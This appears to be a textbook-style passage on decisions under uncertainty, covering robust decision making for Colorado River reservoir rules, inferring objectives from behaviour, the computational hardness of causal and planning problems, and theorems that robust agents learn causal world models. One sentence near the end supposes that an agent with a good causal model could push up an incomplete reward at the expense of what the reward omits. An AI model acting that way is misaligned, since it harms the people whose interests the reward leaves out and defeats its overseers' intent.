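Sometimes people can't agree on probabilities for the future or on how much each objective should count. Robust decision making looks for policies that do acceptably across a wide range of assumptions about both. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes it as an analysis of many scenarios and objectives that aims for better decisions, not better predictions. It usually has four steps:

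1. The people involved list their objectives, the available actions and the main uncertainties, and agree on a model that connects them.
2. Analysts simulate each candidate policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They identify the conditions under which each policy fails to meet its goals.
4. They compare the trade-offs and revise the policies, often by adding rules for changing course when warning signs appear.

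A common measure of robustness is the share of futures in which a policy reaches a minimum standard. Analysts can also apply it to unknown weights. Suppose the clinic spreads possible weights evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 and requires a score of at least 5.5. The option (6, 6) passes at every weight, and each of the others passes at 37.5% of them. If the clinic requires 6.5, (6, 6) never passes and the others pass at 12.5% each. Robust decision making therefore still requires a value judgment, because someone has to set the standard.

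### Planning for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. A drought began there in 2000, and the rules for the river's two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency in charge of the dams, had found that its earlier probability-based forecasts failed to convey the real risk. Its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) compares possible new rules in 400 futures with different river flows.

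The table shows the share of futures in which each set of rules met three goals throughout 2027–2039. The first is to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet, just above the level at which its dam can no longer produce power. The second is to keep Lake Mead above 975 feet, for a similar reason. The third is to avoid the large forced cuts that happen when Lake Mead is nearly too low to release water. The last column gives the largest planned cut to users of the lower river, in millions of acre-feet a year, including an assumed share for Mexico.

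| Rules | Powell stays above 3,500 ft | Mead stays above 975 ft | No forced cuts | Largest planned cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 4% | 32% | 41% | 0.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 19% | 62% | 68% | 1.48 |
| Supply Driven, cuts by legal priority | 35% | 69% | 77% | 2.1 |
| Supply Driven, proportional cuts | 35% | 81% | 88% | 2.1 |
| Preferred (modeled version) | 58% | 72% | 95% | 3.6 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 81% | 74% | 88% | 3.0 |
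| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 94% | 77% | 94% | 4.0 |

Larger planned cuts generally protect the reservoirs better, but no set of rules is best on every measure. Even under the three most protective sets, Lake Mead was seriously low in the driest futures, falling below 975 feet in 49% to 59% of months.

The Bureau of Reclamation also looked for the conditions under which each set of rules fails. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), written for an earlier draft, explains the method. An algorithm searches for a river flow that separates successes from failures, choosing one so that about 90% of the futures predicted to succeed actually do.

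According to the final analysis, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet at least once by 2036 under the Supply Driven rules if the river's flow averaged 12.5 million acre-feet or less over ten years. The threshold was 10.1 million for the preferred rules and 8.1 million for Maximum Operational Flexibility. The driest ten years on record, 2012–2021, averaged 11.8 million, and estimates for 2026 suggest a new low of about 11.5 million. People who disagree about the chance of a worse drought can still see that the Supply Driven rules would probably fail if recent conditions continued.

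The percentages in the table aren't probabilities, because they depend on which 400 futures the bureau chose. The bureau uses them mainly to rank the sets of rules, but the ranking also depends on what counts as success. One measure is whether Lake Powell is above a given level in April or November of every year. If that level is 3,500 feet, Maximum Operational Flexibility succeeds in 97% of futures and Enhanced Coordination in 88%. If it is 3,523 feet, the historical low, Enhanced Coordination does better, succeeding in 29% of futures compared with 24% for Maximum Operational Flexibility.

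### Different goals can explain the same behavior

Learning an objective from behavior has an identification problem like the one with the two coins. An owner who chooses (10, 0) from the clinic's original three options could have any weight from 0.6 to 1, and watching the same choice a thousand times wouldn't narrow that range.

The observer also has to assume something about how well people choose, because behavior alone cannot distinguish someone who maximizes a reward from someone who minimizes its negative. Few people consistently choose what they want least, but less extreme errors cause the same difficulty. A patient who skips a treatment may not value it, or may have forgotten it. In inverse reward design, β and the formula around it express an assumption about how designers make mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, the algorithm can infer the wrong reward.

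This ambiguity doesn't always matter. If the same action is best under every remaining reward, as when the clinic's weight is at least 0.6, the program can choose it without determining which reward is right. Designers can also reduce the ambiguity by observing people in more varied situations. If (8, 4) is also available and the owner still chooses (10, 0), the weight must be at least two thirds. To check the assumption about mistakes, designers need other evidence, such as how often people get a question wrong when the right answer is clear.

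### When the true objective is not in the set

A program can also become confident in the wrong objective if the right one is not among those it considers. Suppose the clinic's owner judges each option by its lower score. The owner prefers (6, 6) to both (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the program concludes that w is between 0.4 and 0.6. Then (9, 4) becomes available. Its weighted score is 4 + 5w, which is between 6 and 7, so it is at least as good as (6, 6) at every remaining weight. The program recommends it with a worst regret of zero, but the owner would choose (6, 6).

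Assigning probabilities to possible objectives doesn't guarantee that a program will identify the right one. If the prior gives the right objective a probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the evidence. The program may then concentrate its probability on whichever wrong objective fits the evidence best.

Designers can include more kinds of objectives from the start. *Active Inverse Reward Design* requires only a prior over the possible true rewards and a practical way to update it, so the set of possible objectives could include rules such as "judge by the lower score". But a larger set usually takes more questions to narrow. Designers can also have the program occasionally ask a question whose answer it can already predict. If it predicts that the owner will choose (9, 4) and the owner chooses (6, 6) instead, the model is missing something.

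Neither remedy helps with a feature that the program can't represent at all. A robot whose sensors can't distinguish flower beds from grass can't be uncertain about the value of flower beds in particular. This is the earlier problem of the incomplete objective, and people still need to be able to notice damage to the flower beds and correct the robot.

### Disagreement hidden in an average

Developers often combine comparisons from many people as if one person had made them all. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that when the data leave out something that affects people's answers, such as who they are, the standard method ranks the options by their Borda count. This count depends on how often each option beats the others, not on how strongly people feel.

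Suppose 60% of people belong to one group and 40% to another, and they value three answers from a language model as follows:

| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the data compare only X and Y, X wins 60% of the time and gets the higher score, even though it is worthless to 40% of people. If the data compare each pair of answers equally often, X still wins 60% of its comparisons, but Y wins 70%, because everyone prefers it to Z. The top answer changes from X to Y although nobody's opinion of either has changed.

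A model can show the disagreement by predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. X would score either 6 or 0, while Y would score 5 with everyone. A cautious developer could then choose Y. If the developers know which group each person belongs to, they can also train a separate preference model for each group.

Both replies require suitable data. If each person makes only one comparison, a 60–40 split could come from two groups with firm opinions or from a single group of people who all waver. Asking the same people several times can distinguish these cases, but it doesn't settle how much each group's preferences should count.

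The Colorado River analysis reported the cuts for each state separately, which revealed a difference between policies that the totals didn't show. In the driest futures, Enhanced Coordination and Maximum Operational Flexibility had almost the same typical total cut, 3.0 and 3.1 million acre-feet a year. But Enhanced Coordination cut Arizona's and California's allotments by a third each, while Maximum Operational Flexibility cut Arizona's by 59% and California's by 17%.

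Even with this information, the seven states that share the river could not agree on long-term rules. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) therefore sets only a maximum for the cuts over the next ten years. It leaves their actual size and each state's share to shorter-term guidelines, normally for two years at a time, and gives priority to any agreement the states reach.

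## How much computation do these problems demand?

A program can have a correct model and clear objectives and still be unable to find the best decision in a reasonable time. Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers doubt that one exists. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose own solutions are quick to check. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They are at least as hard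 as NP-complete problems.

For n = 100, an algorithm that needs n² steps takes 10,000 steps. One that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. But these formulas describe how the number of steps grows in the worst case. A particular case may be small or have a helpful structure, and a program may then solve it exactly in seconds.

### Finding graphs, experiments and bounds

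An analyst who knows the causal graph can easily check whether the data determine an effect. The ID algorithm, which returns either a formula for the effect or a failure, runs in polynomial time (Akbari, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2022, *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification*). Calculating the formula's value can still be slow, because the formula may sum over very many combinations of values.

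Finding the graph is harder. Many programs search for the graph with the best score, which rewards fit and penalizes complexity. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs without cycles. That number alone doesn't make the problem hard, since a computer can quickly find the shortest route on a road map with as many routes. But Chickering, Meek and Heckerman (2012), in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard*, prove that finding the best-scoring graph is NP-hard. They show that a fast graph learner could also solve a known hard problem, removing as few arrows as possible from a diagram so that no cycle remains.

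"Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard" proves that finding the highest-scoring graph is NP-hard when each variable has finitely many values and the score is consistent, meaning that with enough data it favors the simplest graph that can reproduce the distribution exactly. More records wouldn't make the problem easier, because the theorem already gives the learner the exact distribution. The problem also remains NP-hard when each variable is limited to k direct causes, for any k of 3 or more.

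The search becomes efficient if some graph accounts for exactly the dependencies in the data, there are no hidden variables, and the analyst knows a limit on the number of direct causes. Knowing the order of the variables, for example from their timing, can also make it efficient under a similar condition. Chickering and colleagues think such conditions are unlikely to hold in most real problems. Even the best-scoring graph may not be the causal one, because different graphs can fit the data equally well. With two variables, for example, X → Y and Y → X can fit any data equally well.

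If records don't determine an effect, an analyst may want the cheapest set of experiments that would. The ID algorithm fails because of patterns in the graph called hedges, so the experiments have to set at least one suitable variable in every hedge. For example, three hedges might contain A and S, B and S, and C and S. If setting A, B or C costs 2 each and setting S costs 5, choosing the cheapest variable in each hedge costs 6, but setting S alone covers all three hedges for 5. Such savings become hard to find when there are many overlapping hedges.

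Akbari and colleagues prove (Corollary 9) that this problem is NP-complete when the analyst knows the graph and the total cost is the sum of the costs of setting each variable. It remains NP-complete even if every variable costs the same. They also prove that, under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a cost much below ln n times the minimum, where n is the number of variables. For 100 variables, ln n is about 4.6. In practice, researchers can often still find exact answers. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) reports that rewriting the search for standard solvers made it orders of magnitude faster.

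Experiments can also reveal the causal graph by showing the direction of arrows that observational data leave open. *Experimental Design for Cost-Aware Learning of Causal Graphs* (2018) proves in its Theorem 8 that finding the cheapest set of experiments to do this is NP-hard, although an efficient method exists for finding the smallest set. Finding the cheapest set is NP-hard even for chordal graphs, in which every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut, and these are the graphs that observational data leave unresolved.

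The tightest bounds on an effect are hard to compute as well. Manski's bounds take a line of arithmetic because they involve one action and one outcome. In a larger graph, the program has to consider every way in which a variable could respond to its direct causes. A yes-or-no variable can respond to one yes-or-no cause in four ways: always yes, always no, the same as the cause, or the opposite. With n causes, the number of ways is

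2^(2ⁿ)

which is 16 for two causes, 65,536 for four and more than 4 billion for five. In 1997, Balke and Pearl gave each way an unknown probability and used linear programming to find the highest and lowest effects consistent with the data. According to Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds*, this is feasible only for very small models.

Their Theorem 3 shows that calculating the effects of interventions on a single variable is NP-hard even in a polytree, a graph in which at most one path connects any two variables. The theorem covers variables with finitely many values and assumes the analyst knows the equations connecting the variables but not the probabilities of the hidden ones.

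### Planning when the state is hidden

A program that controls a dam can usually measure the water level. If there are 10 possible levels and 20 days, a policy needs only 200 entries, one for each level on each day, and the program can fill them in by working backwards from the last day. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that such problems can be solved in polynomial time, although spreading the work over many processors probably won't speed it up much. When part of the state is hidden, the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete.

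Suppose a doctor can't see whether an infection has reached a patient's bone. Each day the doctor chooses a treatment, and then a test comes back positive or negative. The best treatment on day 20 may depend on all 19 earlier results, so a complete plan for 20 days covers about a million possible histories (2²⁰ − 1). Replacing each history with the current probability of a bone infection doesn't generally make the plan much shorter, because different histories can lead to different probabilities.

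The program can find the value of the best plan without storing all of it. It can follow one history to the end, record the result, then go back a step and reuse the memory for the next history. The memory it needs grows only with the number of days, so it stays polynomial, though the time still grows exponentially.

A game with a long list of conditions shows why planning with hidden states is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. The program and a random process take turns setting switches on or off. The program observes every switch, but only one condition counts, and it is drawn before the game and kept hidden. To guarantee a win, the program needs a plan that satisfies every condition however the random switches are set. Deciding whether such a plan exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem, so a fast algorithm for planning with hidden states would solve that problem quickly too.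 If the program could observe which condition had been drawn, it could ignore the others and the game would be easy.

Finding a plan that is only slightly worse than the best is still hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, polynomial-time algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a result within a fixed factor or a fixed amount of the best. A designer therefore has to choose between such a guarantee and speed.

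### Fronts that are too long to list

With several objectives, the answer itself can be too long to write down. Suppose a route has n stages, numbered from 0, and each stage offers two roads. One road at stage i costs 2ⁱ euros and no time, and the other costs 2ⁱ minutes and no money:

(2ⁱ, 0) or (0, 2ⁱ)

With three stages, the costs are 1, 2 and 4, and the eight routes cost (0, 7), (1, 6), (2, 5) and so on up to (7, 0) in euros and minutes. Each route has a different total in euros, but its euros and minutes always add up to the same number, so a route that saves money takes more time. With n stages, all 2ⁿ routes are therefore Pareto-optimal. For 20 stages there are 1,048,576 of them. Because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of stages, no algorithm can list them all in polynomial time.

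A much shorter list can be nearly as useful. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, look for a set of solutions that approximately covers the front. For a tolerance of 10%, the set must contain, for every possible route, one that costs at most 10% more in euros and at most 10% more in minutes. Such a set is easy to construct for the 20-stage route:

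1. Divide the possible costs in euros into slices, each ending 10% above where it starts: 1 to 1.1, 1.1 to 1.21, and so on.
2. In each slice that contains any routes, keep the one that takes the least time.
3. Keep the route that costs no euros as well.

The route kept in each slice is at least as fast as any other in that slice and costs at most 10% more in euros. Since 1.1¹⁴⁶ is more than 2²⁰, 146 slices are enough, and the list has at most 147 routes instead of a million. But eleven well-chosen routes would be enough here, with costs of about 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the maximum.

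Papadimitriou and Yannakakis prove in Theorem 1 that, under very general conditions, a short list of this kind exists for any tolerance and any fixed number of objectives. Its length depends on the number of digits in the costs, not on the number of solutions, but it can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. If each objective had the same range as in the example, the method would allow for about 21,000 routes with three objectives and 3 million with four.

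A short list may exist and still be hard to find. Their Theorem 2 shows that one can be found in polynomial time exactly when a polynomial-time program can take a target for each objective and either find a solution that meets every target or establish that no solution beats all of them by the chosen tolerance. Such a program exists for shortest routes, even though it is NP-hard to decide whether a particular route is Pareto-optimal. Cutting a network in two at the lowest cost is easy when each link has one kind of cost, but when each link has two, no such program exists unless P = NP.

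The problem is also easier when any mixture of two solutions is itself a solution, as when a hospital draws lots between policies. If the objectives are linear too, approximating the Pareto front is about as easy as optimizing a single objective.

In *Near Admissible Algorithms for Multiobjective Search*, Perny and Spanjaard discard options that others nearly beat on every objective when searching for routes, while keeping a guarantee on the final result. This made the search significantly faster in their experiments.

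### When almost every option is Pareto-optimal

Removing the options that aren't Pareto-optimal is a first step that takes little computation, but it eliminates fewer options as the number of objectives grows. The table shows how many of 1,000 options are expected to be Pareto-optimal if their scores are random and independent across objectives.

| Objectives | Pareto-optimal options out of 1,000 |
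|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |

The figure for two objectives is easy to derive. Sort the options from best to worst on the first objective. The option in place i is Pareto-optimal only if it has the best second score among the first i, and the chance of that is 1/i. The expected number is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5

With three objectives, the option ranked i-th on one objective must be Pareto-optimal among the first i options on the other two. The chance of that is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i)/i. Adding these chances for all the options gives an expected total of about 28.8 Pareto-optimal options.

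Real objectives are rarely independent. Fewer options are Pareto-optimal when those that do well on one objective also tend to do well on the others, and more are when the objectives conflict. In the route example, two objectives were enough to make every option Pareto-optimal. A city that compares 1,000 traffic plans on ten unrelated measures could discard fewer than a quarter of them for not being Pareto-optimal. To narrow down the rest, it would need some information about what people prefer.

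### Settling for an approximate answer

Designers usually accept an answer that may not be the best. When the answer is a set of bounds on an effect, the direction of the error matters a great deal. Zaffalon and colleagues start from many random guesses about the hidden variables and adjust each guess until the model fits the data. Each fitted model gives one possible effect, and the lowest and highest form a range. These effects are all possible, but the search may miss more extreme ones, so the range can be too narrow. The method also estimates how far the range may be from the exact bounds.

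A range that is too narrow can make a risky policy look safe. For the hospital whose new treatment changes the success rate by between −10 and +30 points, minimax regret switched 75% of patients and limited the worst regret to 7.5 points. If the search had found only −2 to +30, the same rule would switch 94%, and the true worst regret would be 9.4 points.

*Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) makes the calculation easier by requiring only the assumptions that the question implies, rather than a full causal graph. The resulting bounds are usually wider than those from a correct graph, which may lead to excessive caution but not to false confidence.

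Programs that look for a best-scoring graph often use local search. They change one arrow at a time, keep changes that improve the score, and stop when no single change helps. *Structure Learning of Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2011) warns that the final graph can be far from the best one, especially when there are few records compared with the number of variables.

Finding the cause of a single past event involves a similar compromise. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it first. The bottle would still have broken without her throw, because Billy's rock would have hit it. To recognize her throw as the cause, a program has to hold some facts fixed, such as Billy's rock not hitting the bottle, and it may have to try many combinations of facts. The problem is NP-complete. The algorithm in *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles,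 2025) keeps only a limited number of promising combinations at each stage. Keeping more of them takes longer but finds more of the causes. The user has to supply a formula for judging which combinations are promising.

A designer planning with hidden states can limit the search to policies with a short description, such as "change the drug after two positive tests in a row". *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best small policy is NP^PP-complete. Most researchers believe that NP^PP-complete problems are easier than PSPACE-complete ones but still can't be solved in polynomial time. Even calculating the exact average reward of one small policy is hard in general. The restriction also excludes policies that need a longer description, and one of those may be much better.

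A program can estimate a policy's value by simulation instead of calculating it exactly. With 2,500 simulated patients, it can estimate any success rate with a standard error of at most 1 percentage point, no matter how many hidden states the model has. But the estimate is only probably close, and simulation can miss rare disasters. If a policy kills one patient in 10,000, there is a 78% chance that none of the 2,500 simulated patients dies from it.

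Calculating an exact minimax rule is also NP-hard in general. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues instead compute a nearly optimal mixture of procedures from a fixed list. When the list grows from 100 procedures to 10,000, the maximum number of rounds they need only roughly doubles, from 3,685 to 7,369. But the algorithm must evaluate every procedure on the list in each round, and the guarantee doesn't cover procedures that the designer left out.

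Some problems have too many possible decision rules to list. Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, consider a choice between two treatments after 300 trial results for each. Symmetry reduces the number of rules without randomization, but more than 10¹³⁶³⁶ remain. They treat the problem as a game between a policymaker, who chooses a rule, and nature, which chooses the true success rates. Each side in turn picks its best reply to the average of the other's past choices. The policymaker's best reply follows from Bayes' rule, so the program doesn't have to list the rules.

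After 2,000 rounds, which took 51 minutes on a desktop computer, the program had a rule with a calculated worst-case regret of 0.006939. That is slightly below the lowest possible value, known to be 0.006940, so the difference must come from rounding or from the program checking only a grid of success rates, which can miss a worse case between grid points.

The grid also limits the method. With 100 possible success rates for each treatment, two treatments give 10,000 combinations, and five give 10 billion. Guggenberger and Huang have no general upper limit on how many rounds the method needs, but after each round the program can calculate how far its current rule might be from the best one for the grid, so the user can decide when to stop.

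## Do learning agents get round these limits?

Many AI systems learn to act without being given a causal graph, either by trial and error or from large collections of text and other records. Since 2024, several theorems have shown that, under certain conditions, such a system must still learn what causes what to cope with situations it never met in training. If it does well after enough kinds of change, it must have learned a causal world model, which is an internal model of how its environment would respond to interventions.

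### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision to maximize a known utility function after someone intervenes on variables in its environment. An intervention may fix a variable at one value, shift all its values, or randomly mix several such changes. If the agent chooses optimally after every such intervention, its choices are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence its utility. This holds for almost all decision problems that meet the theorem's assumptions.

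The earlier umbrella decision shows how the proof works. With scores of 5 for taking the umbrella and 10 or 0 for leaving it, the best choice switches when the chance of rain passes 50%. Suppose an assistant makes this choice without seeing the weather, but somebody tells it how the weather system has changed. In this invented town, a weather front is present on 30% of days. It rains on 80% of days with a front and 20% of days without one. An observer who knows none of these numbers can work them out from the assistant's choices:

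1. Make a front certain, and prevent rain with probability q. The assistant stops taking the umbrella when q passes 37.5%. At that point the chance of rain is 50%, so 0.625 · r = 0.5, and the chance of rain with a front, r, is 80%.
2. Remove the front, and force rain with probability q. The assistant starts taking the umbrella when q passes 37.5%, so 0.375 + 0.625 · r = 0.5, and the chance of rain without a front is 20%.
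3. Leave the front alone, and force rain with probability q. The assistant starts taking the umbrella when q passes about 19.4%, so it normally rains on 38% of days. A front must then be present on 30% of days, because 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38.

The first two answers differ, so fronts cause rain. If the variable had been a barometer reading, which correlates with rain but doesn't cause it, setting the reading would not have moved the switching point. The general proof also involves finding the mixtures of interventions at which the best choice changes. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition that to control an outcome, an agent must know how the outcome's direct causes affect it, how their own causes affect them, and so on.

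An imperfect agent reveals only an approximate model. If the assistant may lose up to 0.5 points, it can switch anywhere between a 45% and a 55% chance of rain. The first step then puts r between 73% and 89%. Richens and Everitt prove that, when the permitted regret is small, the error in each probability grows in proportion to it. The recovered graph may also lack some weak arrows. For example, this assistant might ignore a front that changed the chance of rain by only 2 percentage points.

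The paper also proves a converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find good policies after any such change and for any utility function that depends on the modeled variables.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the environment. Taking an umbrella meets this condition, but releasing water from a dam doesn't, because each release changes later water levels.
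- The best choice depends on the environment. If the umbrella were best in all weather, the assistant's choices would reveal nothing about rain.
- The variables include every common cause of the others, though the agent doesn't have to observe them all.
- The agent has low regret after interventions on every variable in the environment, including hidden ones.

The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced cases. For example, a variable might change how widely an outcome varies but not its average, so an agent that maximizes average utility would have no reason to respond to the variable.

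The agent in the theorem also knows which change has happened. The conclusion still holds for agents that don't know, because an agent that copes with unannounced changes could cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, drop the assumption that an agent's decision does not affect its environment. Their example is a factory robot that moves around, handles tools and transforms products. They give an algorithm that recovers causal knowledge from an agent's optimal policies and can start from causal facts the observer already knows. They also identify conditions under which an observer can recover the full causal model from one robust agent and use it to derive the best policies for other agents in the same environment. This extends the result to many more decisions,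 since most robots and many medical treatments change the situation they respond to. But the algorithm works from optimal policies, which real agents seldom have.

### New goals need less causal knowledge than new environments

An agent may also face new goals in an environment that stays the same. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what such an agent must know. In their setting, the environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current state and can eventually reach any other. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as fetching a part and then fitting it, or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is its number of steps. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

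Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. They prove that an observer can recover P from the agent's policy with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a part 30% of the time. The robot must try 100 times, and its first move commits it to the goal of succeeding either "at most k times" or "more than k times". An optimal robot chooses "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 onwards. An observer can infer from this switch that the gripper works about 30% of the time, without ever seeing it used.

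For this gripper, the formula gives the following limits on the error, in percentage points.

| Greatest depth n | At least 90% of the best chance (δ = 0.1) | At least 10% of the best chance (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 | 65 |
| 101 | 7 | 20 |
| 10,001 | 0.7 | 2 |

An agent that keeps a fixed share of the best possible success rate on very long goals must have learned an accurate model, even if it usually fails. But it may know little about rare events. For an accident that happens once in 1,000 attempts, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the true probability, so a robot could meet this standard and still treat the accident as impossible.

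Agents that optimise only for the next state don't need a world model in this sense. If such an agent chooses the better of two grippers, its choice shows which is more likely to work, but not whether that gripper succeeds 5% or 95% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even when an agent of this kind is optimal, its choices place no useful limit on any transition probability.

One experiment tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

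An agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new environments. Suppose the state consists of a room's temperature and a thermometer reading taken at the same moment. An agent that knows how each action changes the pair can plan for any goal involving them. It doesn't need to know whether the temperature sets the reading or the other way round, because both causal directions can give the same transition probabilities. It does need to know this if somebody tapes the needle in place, because it must then predict whether the room will still warm up.

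### Average performance and hidden states

Both theorems by Richens and his co-authors require good performance on every change or goal in a large set. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only low regret on average and allows agents to choose at random. The proofs turn prediction into bets on whether an event will follow a planned series of actions. Let m be the distance between the event's probability and 50%, and w the agent's chance of making the wrong bet. Its regret, as a share of the best possible success rate, is

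w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the event has a probability of 80%, m is 0.3. An agent that bets against it 10% of the time succeeds 74% of the time instead of 80%, and its regret is 7.5%. An agent with low average regret must therefore get most of the clear cases right. It may still bet wrongly on events with a probability near 50%, because a wrong bet there barely reduces its success rate.

When the agent sees the full state, these bets again reveal an approximate model of the transitions, though the weaker condition on the agent gives a weaker guarantee about the model's accuracy. Longer goals reduce one part of the error bound, but another part depends on the average regret and doesn't shrink as goals get longer. With an average regret of 2%, the bound on the average error never falls below 2 percentage points.

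Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of the state. Suppose two patients have the same latest test result but different histories. A treatment has an 80% chance of succeeding for the first and a 20% chance for the second. An agent that remembers only the latest result must bet the same way on both, so its average regret is at least 37.5%. An agent with lower regret must remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

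Ordinary bets don't reveal the exact probabilities, because an optimal agent bets the same way on a 60% event as on a 90% one. An observer can find them by asking whether the agent would rather bet on the event or on a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the event until the lottery's chance reaches 80%, the event's probability is about 80%.

These theorems cover the effects of interventions but not the effects on individuals, which even experiments may not reveal. Nayebi proves that individual effects generally can't be inferred from a perfect model of the transitions either. Nayebi also notes that an agent doesn't have to track differences that never affect its test results.

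### Why the identification problem remains

The theorems assume an agent that already performs well, and don't show that any training method will produce one. If the training data fit two causal models that imply different best actions, the agent can't learn from that data which model is right.

In the earlier two-coin example, Y either copies X or shares a hidden cause with it. Suppose somebody sets X to 1 and offers the agent a choice between 0.75 points for certain and a bet that pays 1 point if Y is 1. The bet is worth 1 point if Y copies X and 0.5 if it doesn't, so the wrong choice loses 0.25 points either way. Choosing at random with equal chances limits the worst expected regret to 0.125 points, and no learning algorithm can do better without further information.

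Richens and Everitt make the same point about systems that learn to predict a label from features, such as a disease from its symptoms. Ordinary records may not show whether the disease causes the symptoms or the reverse. A system that has low regret after changes to the disease or the symptoms must have learned which causes the other, so its developers need stronger assumptions or different data. For example, they could record symptoms in a place where they know something has made the disease more common. If the symptoms became more common there too, that would be evidence that the disease causes them.

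An agent that chooses its own actions can sometimes collect the missing evidence by choosing some of them at random. A surgical program could run such an experiment only if doctors let it try operations on patients. Without such an experiment, the usual conditions for identifying causal effects still apply. Kori and Russo (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that when those conditions aren't met, a world model's prediction for an action doesn't give the action's causal effect.

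It is also hard to show that a particular trained system meets the theorems' conditions. Somebody would have to test the system on interventions across all the relevant variables, but most benchmarks cover only a small selection. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have some causal knowledge, but their theorem doesn't determine how much.

In a 2022 study, Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. This is direct evidence that the model used information about the state of the game, but it doesn't by itself show that a larger model understands the causes of events in a hospital or a company.

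Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can contain enough information to reconstruct a world model even if the agent doesn't use such a model to plan. A causal model also doesn't supply the right objective. An agent with a good causal model could be better at raising an incomplete reward at the expense of whatever that reward omits.

### Does explicit causal structure help?

Designers can build causal structure into an agent instead of relying on training to produce it. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested this on simulated systems with known causal graphs, five with 10 variables and two with 20. The agent chose among six actions, each of which set one or two variables. A forward model predicted the next three steps for each action. The planner rejected every action predicted to push a safety variable past a limit, then chose the remaining action with the most predicted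 progress towards a goal. If it rejected all six, it did nothing.

The causal model, AC-LSCM, learns a separate mechanism for each variable and a graph of which variables affect which. An action replaces the mechanism of the variable it sets. The three baselines were a variational autoencoder (VAE), a recurrent network in the style of the Dreamer system, and a small Transformer. None was a language model. Each learned from 10,000 steps in which random interventions set one variable at a time.

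The baselines had difficulty partly because they had to learn what setting a variable means, so Madapathi also tested them with a wrapper that put the new values directly into the predicted state. The table shows safety violations on a scale where 0 matches a planner with the true simulator and 1 matches a planner that predicts no change.

| Forward model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
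|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-LSCM on observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| VAE with wrapper | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Dreamer-style with wrapper | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Transformer with wrapper | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| AC-LSCM on learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

In the simplest setting, AC-LSCM did better than the VAE in only 8 of 15 paired runs, so its lead was within the noise. Its advantage was clearer when an action set two variables at once, which never happened in training. This fits the theory, because a model with separate mechanisms can combine what it learned about each variable.

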